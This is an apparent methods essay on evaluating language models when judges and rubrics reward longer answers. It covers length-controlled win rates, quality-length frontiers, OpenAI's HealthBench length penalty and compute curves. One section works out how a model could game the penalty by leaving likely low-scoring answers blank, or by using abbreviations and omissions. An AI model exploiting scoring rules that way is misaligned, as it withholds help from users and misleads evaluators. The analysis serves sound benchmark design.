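Suppose a model tends to write more on prompts it handles poorly. A developer tests it with a concise setting and a detailed one against a baseline that always writes 300 tokens.

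| Setting | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 200 tokens, 60% wins | 400 tokens, 40% wins | 300 tokens, 50% wins |
| Detailed | 300 tokens, 66% wins | 500 tokens, 46% wins | 400 tokens, 56% wins |

Within each setting, the longer answers win less often because they answer harder prompts. Between settings, 100 extra tokens add 6 points to the win rate on both kinds of prompt. If that rate holds at other lengths, both settings would win 50% of the time using 300 tokens on every prompt, so the detailed setting would have no advantage at equal length.

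A straight-line regression fitted to each setting would put the concise setting at 50% and the detailed one at 66%, because it would attribute the losses on hard prompts to length. The correction would widen a 6-point gap to 16 points when it should close it. AlpacaEval's instruction term would reduce this error if most models did worse on the same prompts, but not if the prompts were hard only for this model.

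Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a large difference of this kind in reward models. One way to measure a reward model's preference for length is to compare its average scores for long and short answers in a dataset. Reber and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, changing only its length. GPT-4o also tended to fix typos and make other small changes, so they had it rewrite the new version back to the original length category and compared the two rewritten versions. The unintended changes should appear in both and cancel out.

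Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length, using film reviews selected so that longer ones were more often positive. The simple comparison showed a strong effect of length, while the double rewrite correctly showed almost none. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite. They conclude that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons.

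That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to length-controlled win rates. AlpacaEval compares two answers to the same prompt, which already removes some of the differences between prompts. Rewriting an answer to change only its length also leaves out the information that a request for detail would normally add. The experiment is still good evidence that natural variation in length can be a poor guide to what happens when a developer changes it.

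The same problem may explain why length control removes more of the effect of verbosity prompts for some models than for others. Dubois and colleagues' correction shrank the log-odds gap between the concise and verbose versions of each model by 98% for Mixtral, 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and 42% for Claude 2.1. Claude's remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but it may also be an error if length had a smaller effect across Claude's ordinary answers than asking for more detail did.

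### When the lengths do not overlap

A regression can estimate a model's win rate at the baseline's length only if the model sometimes writes answers of about that length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

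Extrapolation increases the random error. In a straight-line regression,

standard error at equal length = standard error of the average × √(1 + (m/s)²),

where m is the mean difference in length and s is its standard deviation. If m is twice s, a standard error of 1.8 points becomes 4.0. The formula also assumes that the line keeps its shape beyond the data, which nobody can check without more answers.

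The news summaries show that a linear fit can extrapolate badly. The Reddit model's ratings rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters around its usual length of 175. Extended to 475 characters, the average length of an article's first three sentences, that line predicts a rating of 7.86 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the Reddit model would have done better with longer summaries, which is plausible, but the regression can't establish how much better.

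AlpacaEval's tanh term avoids such runaway predictions, but it barely varies when all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. If they are between two and four standard deviations longer, for example, the tanh ranges only from 0.96 to 1.00, too little to reveal the effect of length. The penalty that Dubois and colleagues added to resist truncation pushes the length coefficient towards zero, so the regression will probably attribute most of the wins to the model itself. A model that is wordy on every prompt may therefore keep much of its advantage.

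D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected something like this in their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with five methods, and measured progress mainly with MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. One version, trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, gained 7.0 points of length-controlled win rate but at most 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard. Its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, which is almost the length of the baseline's average answer (about 2,050 characters).

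The case is suggestive at best. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the same training run gained up to 5.1 points, close to the 6.0 of the best run in the study, so its high length-controlled win rate may partly reflect a real improvement. Extreme length also didn't guarantee a high score. Another version's answers grew by 12,669 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 22 points. A lack of overlap makes the estimate unreliable, but it can be either too high or too low.

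A frontier plot shows where two methods can't be compared because only one of them reached those lengths, whereas a length-controlled win rate looks the same whether it is interpolated or extrapolated. Reporting the share of prompts on which the model's answer was within, say, 10% of the baseline's length would make extrapolation visible. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking the model for shorter or longer answers when the lengths overlap too little, which also produces the operating points that a frontier needs.

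When the lengths are already similar, the choice of method hardly matters. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports that raw and length-controlled win rates agreed within 1 to 2 points. This is probably because the source text largely determines a translation's length. The paper also estimates that the length-controlled rate needs about 400 items per comparison, and reports raw rates for its smaller groups.

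### Asking one model for different lengths

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that many prompts have no correct response length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is using a phone or preparing a report. Correcting for length after the fact doesn't resolve that ambiguity. The researchers instead state a length limit in the prompt and test whether the model gives a good answer within it.

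Their test, AlpacaEval-LI, adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts (the other three already had one). For each prompt, the team collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest became the baseline, and its length became the limit. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit.

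Many models exceeded the length limits. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of prompts and won only 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct did so on 10.2% and won 38.5%. On the ordinary test, GPT-4 Turbo ranked higher, with a length-controlled win rate of 55.0% against Llama's 34.4%. GPT-4 Turbo also won about 58% of the comparisons in which it respected the limit, against about 43% for Llama, so it seems to have written better answers when it complied. A developer with a strict limit would still get more usable answers from Llama. A frontier based on mean length would not show this, because a model can meet a limit on average while exceeding it on half of the prompts.

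The team then trained models to follow limits, using a method called length-instruction fine-tuning. It starts from ordinary preference pairs and discards those whose two answers differ by less than 10 words. Each remaining pair produces two new training examples:

1. One example has a limit that both answers meet, and the originally preferred answer stays preferred.
2. The other has a limit between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer meets it. The shorter answer becomes the preferred one, even if people originally chose the longer one.

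The team made 5,954 examples with length limits from 3,200 original pairs and ran DPO on both sets together. With ordinary DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model broke 65.8% of the limits and won 4.6% of comparisons. With the new examples, it broke 7.1% and won 13.6%. Park and colleagues' length correction for DPO helped much less, leaving 45.0% of the limits broken at its stronger setting. That correction makes answers shorter in general but doesn't train the model to write to a particular length.

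The team also ran the trained models on the ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, without limits. "With limits" in the table refers to the training data.

| Starting model | Training | Mean length (words) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | DPO | 211 | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | DPO with limits | 220 | 9.9 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO | 218 | 12.6 | 23.3 |
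| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO with limits | 242 | 12.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 188 | 7.8 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO with limits | 158 | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 308 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO with limits | 285 | 22.7 | 26.5 |

For each starting model, the version with the higher raw win rate also writes longer answers, so neither version dominates the other. The length-controlled win rate still ranks one version higher each time. It is higher for training with limits in three of the four models, although one of those leads is only 0.2 points. These rankings depend on predictions about longer answers, since the baseline averages 324 words and the model with the shortest answers in the table would have to double its usual length to match that.

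The most direct challenge to length control came from the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with length limits. The team gave this model a range of word limits and calculated its length-controlled win rate for each. The score varied from 23% to 29% even though the model's parameters stayed the same, and at the best setting the model matched Mistral Medium, a larger commercial model. The team concludes that developers can still manipulate the score by choosing how long the answers should be.

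Part of the 6-point range is probably noise. A win rate near 26% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the team tried ten limits and all ten versions were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 3.4 points on average, assuming the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for shared prompts.

How to interpret the remaining variation depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to estimate how well the model would do when writing at the baseline's length, it has only one true value, and any variation is regression error. If it is meant to measure how good each set of answers is apart from its length, it should vary with their quality. Either way, a developer who publishes only the best of several scores gains an unfair advantage, which publishing all of them with their average lengths would remove.

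### What a frontier costs

The strongest practical argument for length-controlled win rates is that they require little compute, while training many models for a frontier requires a lot. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, so repeating it at ten settings would have taken about 3,200.

Judging can also be expensive. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints from each of 20 training runs but considered AlpacaEval too costly to run on all of them. They ran it only on the two checkpoints from each run with the best MixEval-Hard scores, which required about 32,000 verdicts instead of the roughly 290,000 needed for all 360.

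Varying the prompt takes less compute to produce a frontier because it requires no further training. Asking one trained model for answers at five lengths requires about 4,000 verdicts on AlpacaEval's prompts. The results describe only that model, not its training method.

Regression is also better suited to controlling for several features at once, because each extra feature adds only a term, whereas a frontier would need another axis. Arena's *sentiment control* uses this approach for the emotional tone of answers. Arena notes that confounders remain a problem, since positive answers may also tend to be better ones.

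Neither method corrects for judge biases other than length bias. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with Mistral Large, Mistral Large's own score rose from 32.7% to 45.5%. The order of the five models they tested stayed the same, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its own frontier would have been far too high at every length.

### Which to report

A public leaderboard can reasonably use length-controlled win rates, because it has to rank many models and can't retrain them. It should also list each model's raw win rate and mean length. Readers can then see how large the correction was and distrust the score of a model whose answers are two or three times as long as the baseline's.

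A paper that claims a better training method should show frontiers, since its claim is about what the method can produce at different lengths. Length-controlled win rates are a useful addition if the paper reports them for every point on the frontier. For an application with a strict length limit, the most relevant figures are the share of answers that meet the limit and the win rate when answers that break it count as losses.

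Weng and colleagues plotted scores against length and compared QGLAS's answers directly with those of competing methods. They then recalculated the scores from the same verdicts with a length term, and had a second judge compare the same answers. QGLAS kept its lead over the other length-control methods in all of these tests, so the result doesn't depend on one judge or one correction.

### Plotting controlled win rates against length

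Developers can check whether a length-controlled win rate is reliable for a particular model by plotting it against length:

1. Ask the model for answers at about five lengths, from half the baseline's average to twice it.
2. Calculate the raw and length-controlled win rates for each set of answers.
3. Plot both against the actual mean length, with error bars, and mark the baseline's length.

If the raw curve rises and the controlled curve is flat, the correction is working as intended and a single controlled score describes the model well. If the controlled curve also rises, either the longer answers are better or the correction is too weak. If the controlled curve falls, the model may be adding padding, or the correction may be too strong. Comparing some answers with baseline answers of the same length, as AdapAlpaca does, can help distinguish these explanations.

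Dubois and colleagues' verbosity prompts give a rough version of this plot, with three points per model. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled score is almost the same with the standard and verbose prompts but 8 points lower with the concise one, so its standard score is a poor guide to the quality of its brief answers.

Plotting two models together also shows whether their ranking depends on length. Under the same prompts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 leads Claude 2.1 by 3 to 5 points each time, so one number is enough to compare them. Against Mixtral, though, GPT-4 goes from 1.4 points behind when both models are concise, a gap that could be noise, to 10.6 points ahead when both are verbose. The length-controlled leaderboard uses only the standard prompt, where GPT-4 leads by 6.5 points, so it doesn't show how the gap changes for users who want shorter or longer answers.

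## Subtracting a fixed price for length

A length-controlled win rate needs a regression on hundreds of verdicts for each model. A simpler correction is to subtract a fixed number of points for every extra character or token. OpenAI does this on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' requests. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the size of the penalty can determine which model ranks first.

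### OpenAI's rule for health answers

HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations, each with a rubric that also deducts points for errors. The raw score is the points earned as a percentage of the positive points available. Rubrics can favour longer answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for adjusting the scores:

adjusted score = raw score − price × (characters − 2,000) / 500.

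HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. An answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses 2.94 points, and one of 1,000 characters gains 2.94. Only the final answer counts towards length, so any reasoning before it is not penalized.

OpenAI estimated the price by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. The price is therefore the number of points that 500 extra characters typically earned those models, not a measure of how much clinicians mind the extra reading. Subtracting it should leave a typical OpenAI model with about the same score at every verbosity setting, which removes the reward for both padding and useful detail.

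OpenAI's system cards give the adjusted score first, followed by the raw score and the mean length. These are the HealthBench results from the May card and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), with a price of 2.99 points per 500 characters:

| Model | Raw score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 2,208 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 2,145 | 50.6 |
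| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 1,724 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.2 Instant has a higher raw score than GPT-5.5 Instant but a lower adjusted one. GPT-5.6 Sol dominates the other models on score and length, so it ranks first under any length penalty, but the size of its lead depends on the penalty. Its lead over GPT-5.5 Instant is 1.2 points on raw score and 3.6 after adjustment, so two thirds of the adjusted lead comes from writing 408 fewer characters. Because the cards give the raw score, adjusted score and length, readers can undo the adjustment or apply a different penalty.

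The rule is linear, so adjusting each answer and then averaging gives the same result as adjusting the average. This no longer holds if the evaluator also clips each answer's score to the range from 0 to 100. A 6,000-character answer with a raw score of 2 has an adjusted score of −9.8, and clipping it to zero would cancel most of the length penalty. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, avoids this by adjusting each of a model's 4,200 grades and clipping only the final average.

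### What a price selects on a frontier

If λ is the price per token, all operating points with the same value of

Q − λL

lie on a straight line with slope λ. To find the checkpoint with the best adjusted score, place a line of that slope above the whole frontier and lower it, without tilting it, until it touches a point. A low price gives a nearly flat line, which touches the frontier at a long, high-scoring checkpoint. A high price gives a steep line, which touches it at a short one. The 2,000-character reference length moves every adjusted score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

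These are the best checkpoints of methods A and B, from the earlier invented example, at several prices per token. The adjusted score is the win rate minus the price per token times the number of tokens.

| Price per 100 tokens | A's best checkpoint | A's adjusted score | B's best checkpoint | B's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 tokens | 60.0 | 320 tokens | 59.0 |
| 1 | 360 tokens | 56.4 | 320 tokens | 55.8 |
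| 3 | 360 tokens | 49.2 | 270 tokens | 49.9 |
| 6 | 300 tokens | 39.0 | 270 tokens | 41.8 |
| 9 | 240 tokens | 30.4 | 230 tokens | 34.3 |

The winner changes when A's 360-token checkpoint and B's 270-token one have equal adjusted scores. A's has a win rate 2 points higher and uses 90 more tokens, so the price at which they tie is

2 / 90 = 0.022 points per token,

or about 2.2 points per 100 tokens. A wins at every lower price and B at every higher one.

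A straight line lowered onto the frontier first touches it on the convex hull, so no price can select a checkpoint below the hull. If a developer can choose from both methods, B's 320-token checkpoint, with a win rate of 59%, is an example. No other checkpoint of either method dominates it, but the line from B's 270-token checkpoint to A's 360-token one passes just above it, at 59.1%. A length limit can select any point on the frontier, and this checkpoint is the best choice for someone whose answers must average no more than 320 tokens.

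### Reporting a range of prices

A paper comparing A and B could therefore report that A scores higher when the length penalty is below 2.2 points per 100 tokens, and B scores higher when it is above. Developers who know roughly what penalty suits their application can then choose a method. Others learn how strongly they would have to prefer short answers before choosing B. For some pairs of methods, the better one changes more than once as the penalty rises, for example when one method has both the shortest and the longest useful checkpoints, so the report should list every range.

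The boundary needs an error bar because it is a ratio of two measured differences. With 805 shared prompts and the correlation assumed earlier, the 2-point gap between the two checkpoints has a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 5.5 points. Dividing by 90 tokens gives a range of −1.7 to 6.1 points per 100 tokens for the boundary. A negative boundary would mean that B is better even with no penalty for length. Developers who resample their prompts to compare frontiers can recalculate the boundary in each resample, though it will be unstable if the two checkpoints' responses are nearly the same length.

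### What the rule does to KMed-31B

KMed-31B is a medical model trained from the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly with rubric-based rewards. The next table compares it with its starting model and two leading models on HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench, and its length penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters. All four models answered without reasoning first, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The lengths are estimates calculated from the gap between the raw and adjusted scores.

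| Model | Hard: raw | Hard: adjusted | Hard: characters | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted | Professional: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 | 50.20 | 43.10 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 | 62.36 | 59.08 | 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 5,500 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 | 37.92 | 34.17 | 3,300 |

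On HealthBench Hard, the length adjustment moves KMed-31B from first place to third. Its 3.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol becomes a 16-point deficit because its answers are more than twice as long. Training improved the model under either score. KMed-31B beats Gemma-4-31B-IT by 18.9 points before adjustment and 6.8 after it.

The prices at which the leader changes show how firm these results are:

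| Test | Better at low prices | Better at high prices | Leader changes at (points per 500 characters) | OpenAI's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | KMed-31B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7 | 3.92 |
| Hard | KMed-31B | Claude Opus 5 | 1.4 | 3.92 |
| Hard | KMed-31B | Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.1 | 3.92 |
| Professional | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 | 1.47 |

GPT-5.6 Sol would overtake KMed-31B on HealthBench Hard even if the length penalty were a fifth of OpenAI's. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol change order at a penalty just below OpenAI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted lead is only 1.3 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for one system's score on the same 525 conversations, so this lead could easily be noise.

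The grader also adds some uncertainty, because OpenAI fitted its length penalties to its own models and grading setup, and a different grader may reward length more or less. Changing the grader from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system from 62.7 to 65.9, a larger difference than many length adjustments make.

An experiment during KMed-31B's development shows how far raw and adjusted scores can diverge. The developers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One added up the criteria separately, and the other asked a judge for a single overall rating with the rubric in view. After 200 training steps, these were the results on HealthBench Hard:

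| Reward | Raw score | Adjusted score | Approximate length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria added up | 56.19 | 3.82 | 8,700 |
| One overall rating | 50.50 | 31.94 | 4,400 |

The developers chose the overall rating over adding up the criteria, which gave a raw score 5.7 points higher but answers twice as long. The two runs tie when about 0.7 points are subtracted per 500 characters, so the choice holds for any deduction well above that.

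The adjusted score of 3.82 is harder to accept. An empty answer that met no criteria would have a raw score of 0 and an adjusted score of 15.7, so the adjustment ranks the longer answers below no answer at all. Some readers might agree with that ranking for an 8,700-character reply to a simple question. But the models in OpenAI's two cards averaged between about 1,450 and 3,000 characters, and a length penalty estimated from models like these may be far too high at 8,700. If extra text adds less to the score as answers grow, a straight line will overstate how much of a very long answer's score came from its length.

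### Writing answers to suit the rule

MDIA, Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, passes each clinical question through several specialised steps built on Google's Gemini models. The step that writes the final answer has a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a hard limit of 4,000. The target range starts at 2,000 characters, where OpenAI's length penalty begins. An answer in that range loses at most 2.9 points, and one at the hard limit loses 5.9. MDIA's final version scored 62.7, against 59.0 for OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, a lead small enough for a difference in length to create or erase.

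A length price is supposed to encourage developers to aim for a particular length. A system that used to write 4,000 characters and now writes 2,500 gains 4.4 points from the adjustment. If its raw score falls by less than that, the new trade-off is better at that price, and users have less to read. On a plot, the system moves along the frontier towards the point with the highest adjusted score. The gain would be misleading only if the developer presented it as better medical knowledge. Reporting the raw score and length before and after the change would prevent that.

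A model could instead game the rule by replacing sentences with abbreviations that patients don't understand, or by leaving out necessary detail and offering to provide it in the next reply. The rule would reward both unless the rubric penalised them.

The bonus for answers under 2,000 characters creates a more serious opportunity. Suppose a model writes 2,000 characters on every HealthBench Hard prompt, scoring 40 on half of them and 5 on the other half. Its adjusted score is 22.5. If it leaves the second half blank and those answers score zero, its raw score falls to 20, but its mean length falls to 1,000 characters and its adjusted score rises to

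20 + 3.92 × 1,000 / 500 = 27.8.

The model gains 5.3 points by refusing to answer half of the questions. It would have to predict which answers will score badly, and rubrics that deduct points for omissions would reduce the gain. Still, this strategy resembles the truncation attack on length-controlled win rates. The incentive would disappear if the evaluator deducted points for characters beyond 2,000 in each answer separately and gave no bonus for shorter answers. The model's score would then fall from 22.5 to 20.

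### Whether every character should cost the same

OpenAI's own estimates suggest that the effect of length varies a great deal between sets of prompts:

| Test | Price per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |

The largest penalty is almost 20 times the smallest. Recent models already score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, so extra text can hardly raise the score. HealthBench Hard is a fifth of HealthBench, so the same answer to the same question loses 3.92 points per 500 characters in the system card's HealthBench Hard row and 2.99 in its HealthBench row. If models lengthen their answers by similar amounts on easy and hard prompts, the penalty for the rest of HealthBench would be about 2.8. If the aim is to cancel the effect of verbosity, a single penalty for the whole test is therefore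 too small for the hard conversations and slightly too large for the others.

The total length penalty also depends only on a model's mean length, so it is the same whether or not the long answers are mostly to hard questions. Setting a length target for each prompt, as Tsymboi and colleagues did in training, would take this into account.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated a length penalty for their own medical benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 284 standard clinical cases and 122 cases built from real laboratory reports. They measured how quickly each model's score rose with length on each kind of case, then averaged the four slopes. The average was 0.0000575 per character on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.9 points per 500 characters on OpenAI's scale.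 That is close to the HealthBench penalty, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the answers were in Chinese, where one character usually carries more information than an English letter.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the adjustment method before evaluating the models and then applied the price to ten systems. On the laboratory cases, the ranking didn't change at all. On the standard cases, Baichuan-M4 stayed first, but Kimi-K3 moved from fourth to second:

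| Model | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.2 | 45.6 |

Kimi-K3 overtakes the other two once the deduction reaches about 0.5 points per 500 characters, less than a fifth of the fitted deduction, so its rise in the ranking doesn't depend on a precise estimate. But Zhao and colleagues warn that asking for more detail changes the content of an answer as well as its length, and that a slope from two models may not suit the other eight. They treat the adjusted scores as a check on the ranking and keep the raw scores as the main result. Repeating the adjustment with the lowest and highest of the four slopes would show how much the averaging matters.

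All of these prices come from rubric scores, and rubrics may not capture what experts value. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks, varying the prompt to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some documents against rubrics and compared others in pairs. The rank correlation with the intended order of quality averaged 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics. If the rubrics barely distinguish better documents from worse ones, a length price fitted to their scores would be weak evidence of whether extra text helps a lawyer.

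The legal experiment can't supply a better price. Asking a model for better work may also change how much it writes, so the lawyers may have been responding partly to length. The three levels also reflect the quality the team intended, and one model wrote every document. A developer could estimate readers' price more directly by having experts compare shorter and longer answers from the same model to the same prompts, and finding the length beyond which they stop preferring the longer one. Comparisons may also be faster to collect, since they took Yang and colleagues' lawyers less than half as long as rubric scoring. Experts should make them under realistic conditions, because a doctor between appointments and a doctor preparing a lecture may value the same paragraph very differently.

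## Plotting quality against compute and cost

OpenAI's length penalty covers only the final answer, which can be a small part of what a model writes. A model that reasons before answering may generate thousands of tokens that neither the user nor the judge sees. A developer can use the same methods to plot quality against total tokens generated instead of answer length, but the horizontal axis then has a different meaning.

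A judge may score a longer answer higher because of its length, but reasoning it isn't shown can't have that effect. If the score rises with more hidden reasoning, the final answer has normally improved. The extra reasoning tokens add money and waiting time but don't bias the judge, so a correction that treated them as padding would remove real improvements. More reasoning can still lengthen the visible answer, as it did for Qwen-Plus on YapBench, so a judged test should record the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately.

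A compute curve shows how one model's score changes with the tokens, money or time it may use on a task. A frontier across models shows the best score any of them reaches for a given amount of these resources. The frontier helps readers choose a model, and the curve then helps them decide how much to let it use.

### Building a compute curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. The researchers evaluated six models on five tests, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit several answers per run. In half of the runs, a message after each submission told the model whether its answer was correct.

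If run i ends with a best score of sᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, its score at budget t is

sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The compute curve shows the average result over all runs at each token budget. Suppose four of five runs first submit a correct answer after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve is then at 40% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% for 5 million and 80% for 10 million. One set of long runs is therefore enough to plot the whole curve.

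A curve built this way cannot fall, because a run counts as solved from its first correct submission even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Someone who receives only the final answer would get a correct one less often than the curve suggests.

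### The case against a single number

Noam Brown argued in a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. Performance increasingly depends on how much computation a model may use while working on a task, so Brown proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute. Many published scores come without a stated compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed.

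A single score leaves out more on some tests than on others. The next table compares each test's usual budget with the largest one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the upper end. The last column shows the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
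|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's budget grew by only 37%, which makes its gain look negligible. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

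AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, gives a larger figure for software, reporting that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. Both results can be true because published budgets range from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A claim that extra compute helps is hard to interpret without the starting budget, since an evaluator at the low end would miss most of the gain that one at the high end already has.

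The token budget can also change how fast AI appears to progress. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's security tasks, the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For example, if time horizons doubled every five months with the larger budget, they would double every eight months with the smaller one. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so a small fixed budget hid part of their improvement.

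These curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line can make expensive gains look cheap. If a model scores 50% at $1 per task and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in cost, 60% costs $10 and 70% costs $100. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines charts of repeated attempts at benchmark problems and finds roughly this pattern between scores of about 20% and 80%.

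### One long run or several short ones

A developer can use 10 million tokens for one long run or for ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each test's largest token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it.

| Test | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
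| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench Hard (share scoring above the median) | 50.1 | 78.4 |

Ten runs beat one long run on every test at these budgets, but at smaller budgets the single long run was often better. The two curves crossed at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where a run needs more tokens to make progress. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly improved scores but more runs improved them a lot, so the flat compute curve doesn't mean that extra compute is useless there.

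The figures for ten runs apply only if someone can recognise the successful one. A programmer can often do this by running tests on the code, but a patient with ten different answers to a medical question usually can't, and so doesn't get the result plotted for ten runs.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) judges longer agent runs against repeated independent runs. It measures quality in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If eleven independent runs are equally likely to produce the best solution, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best of ten will beat the eleventh. Repeating runs and keeping the best solution therefore gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gains eventually fell below this rate, at which point starting again became a better use of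 tokens than continuing.

### Safety thresholds judged at one budget

Many AI companies promise stronger safeguards once a model can perform certain dangerous tasks. If a model fails to reach the threshold on a small budget and its curve is still rising, the test shows only that the model falls short at that budget.

Suppose a threshold is 50%, and a model scores 42% with 10 million tokens, which cost $20. If the model gains 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, it will reach 50% with about 46 million tokens, or $93 per attempt. The model is then below the threshold only for people who would spend less than $93 per attempt. That figure may also fall quickly. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from newer models, so an existing model may get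 cheaper more slowly, but a safety decision can remain in effect after the prices it was based on have changed.

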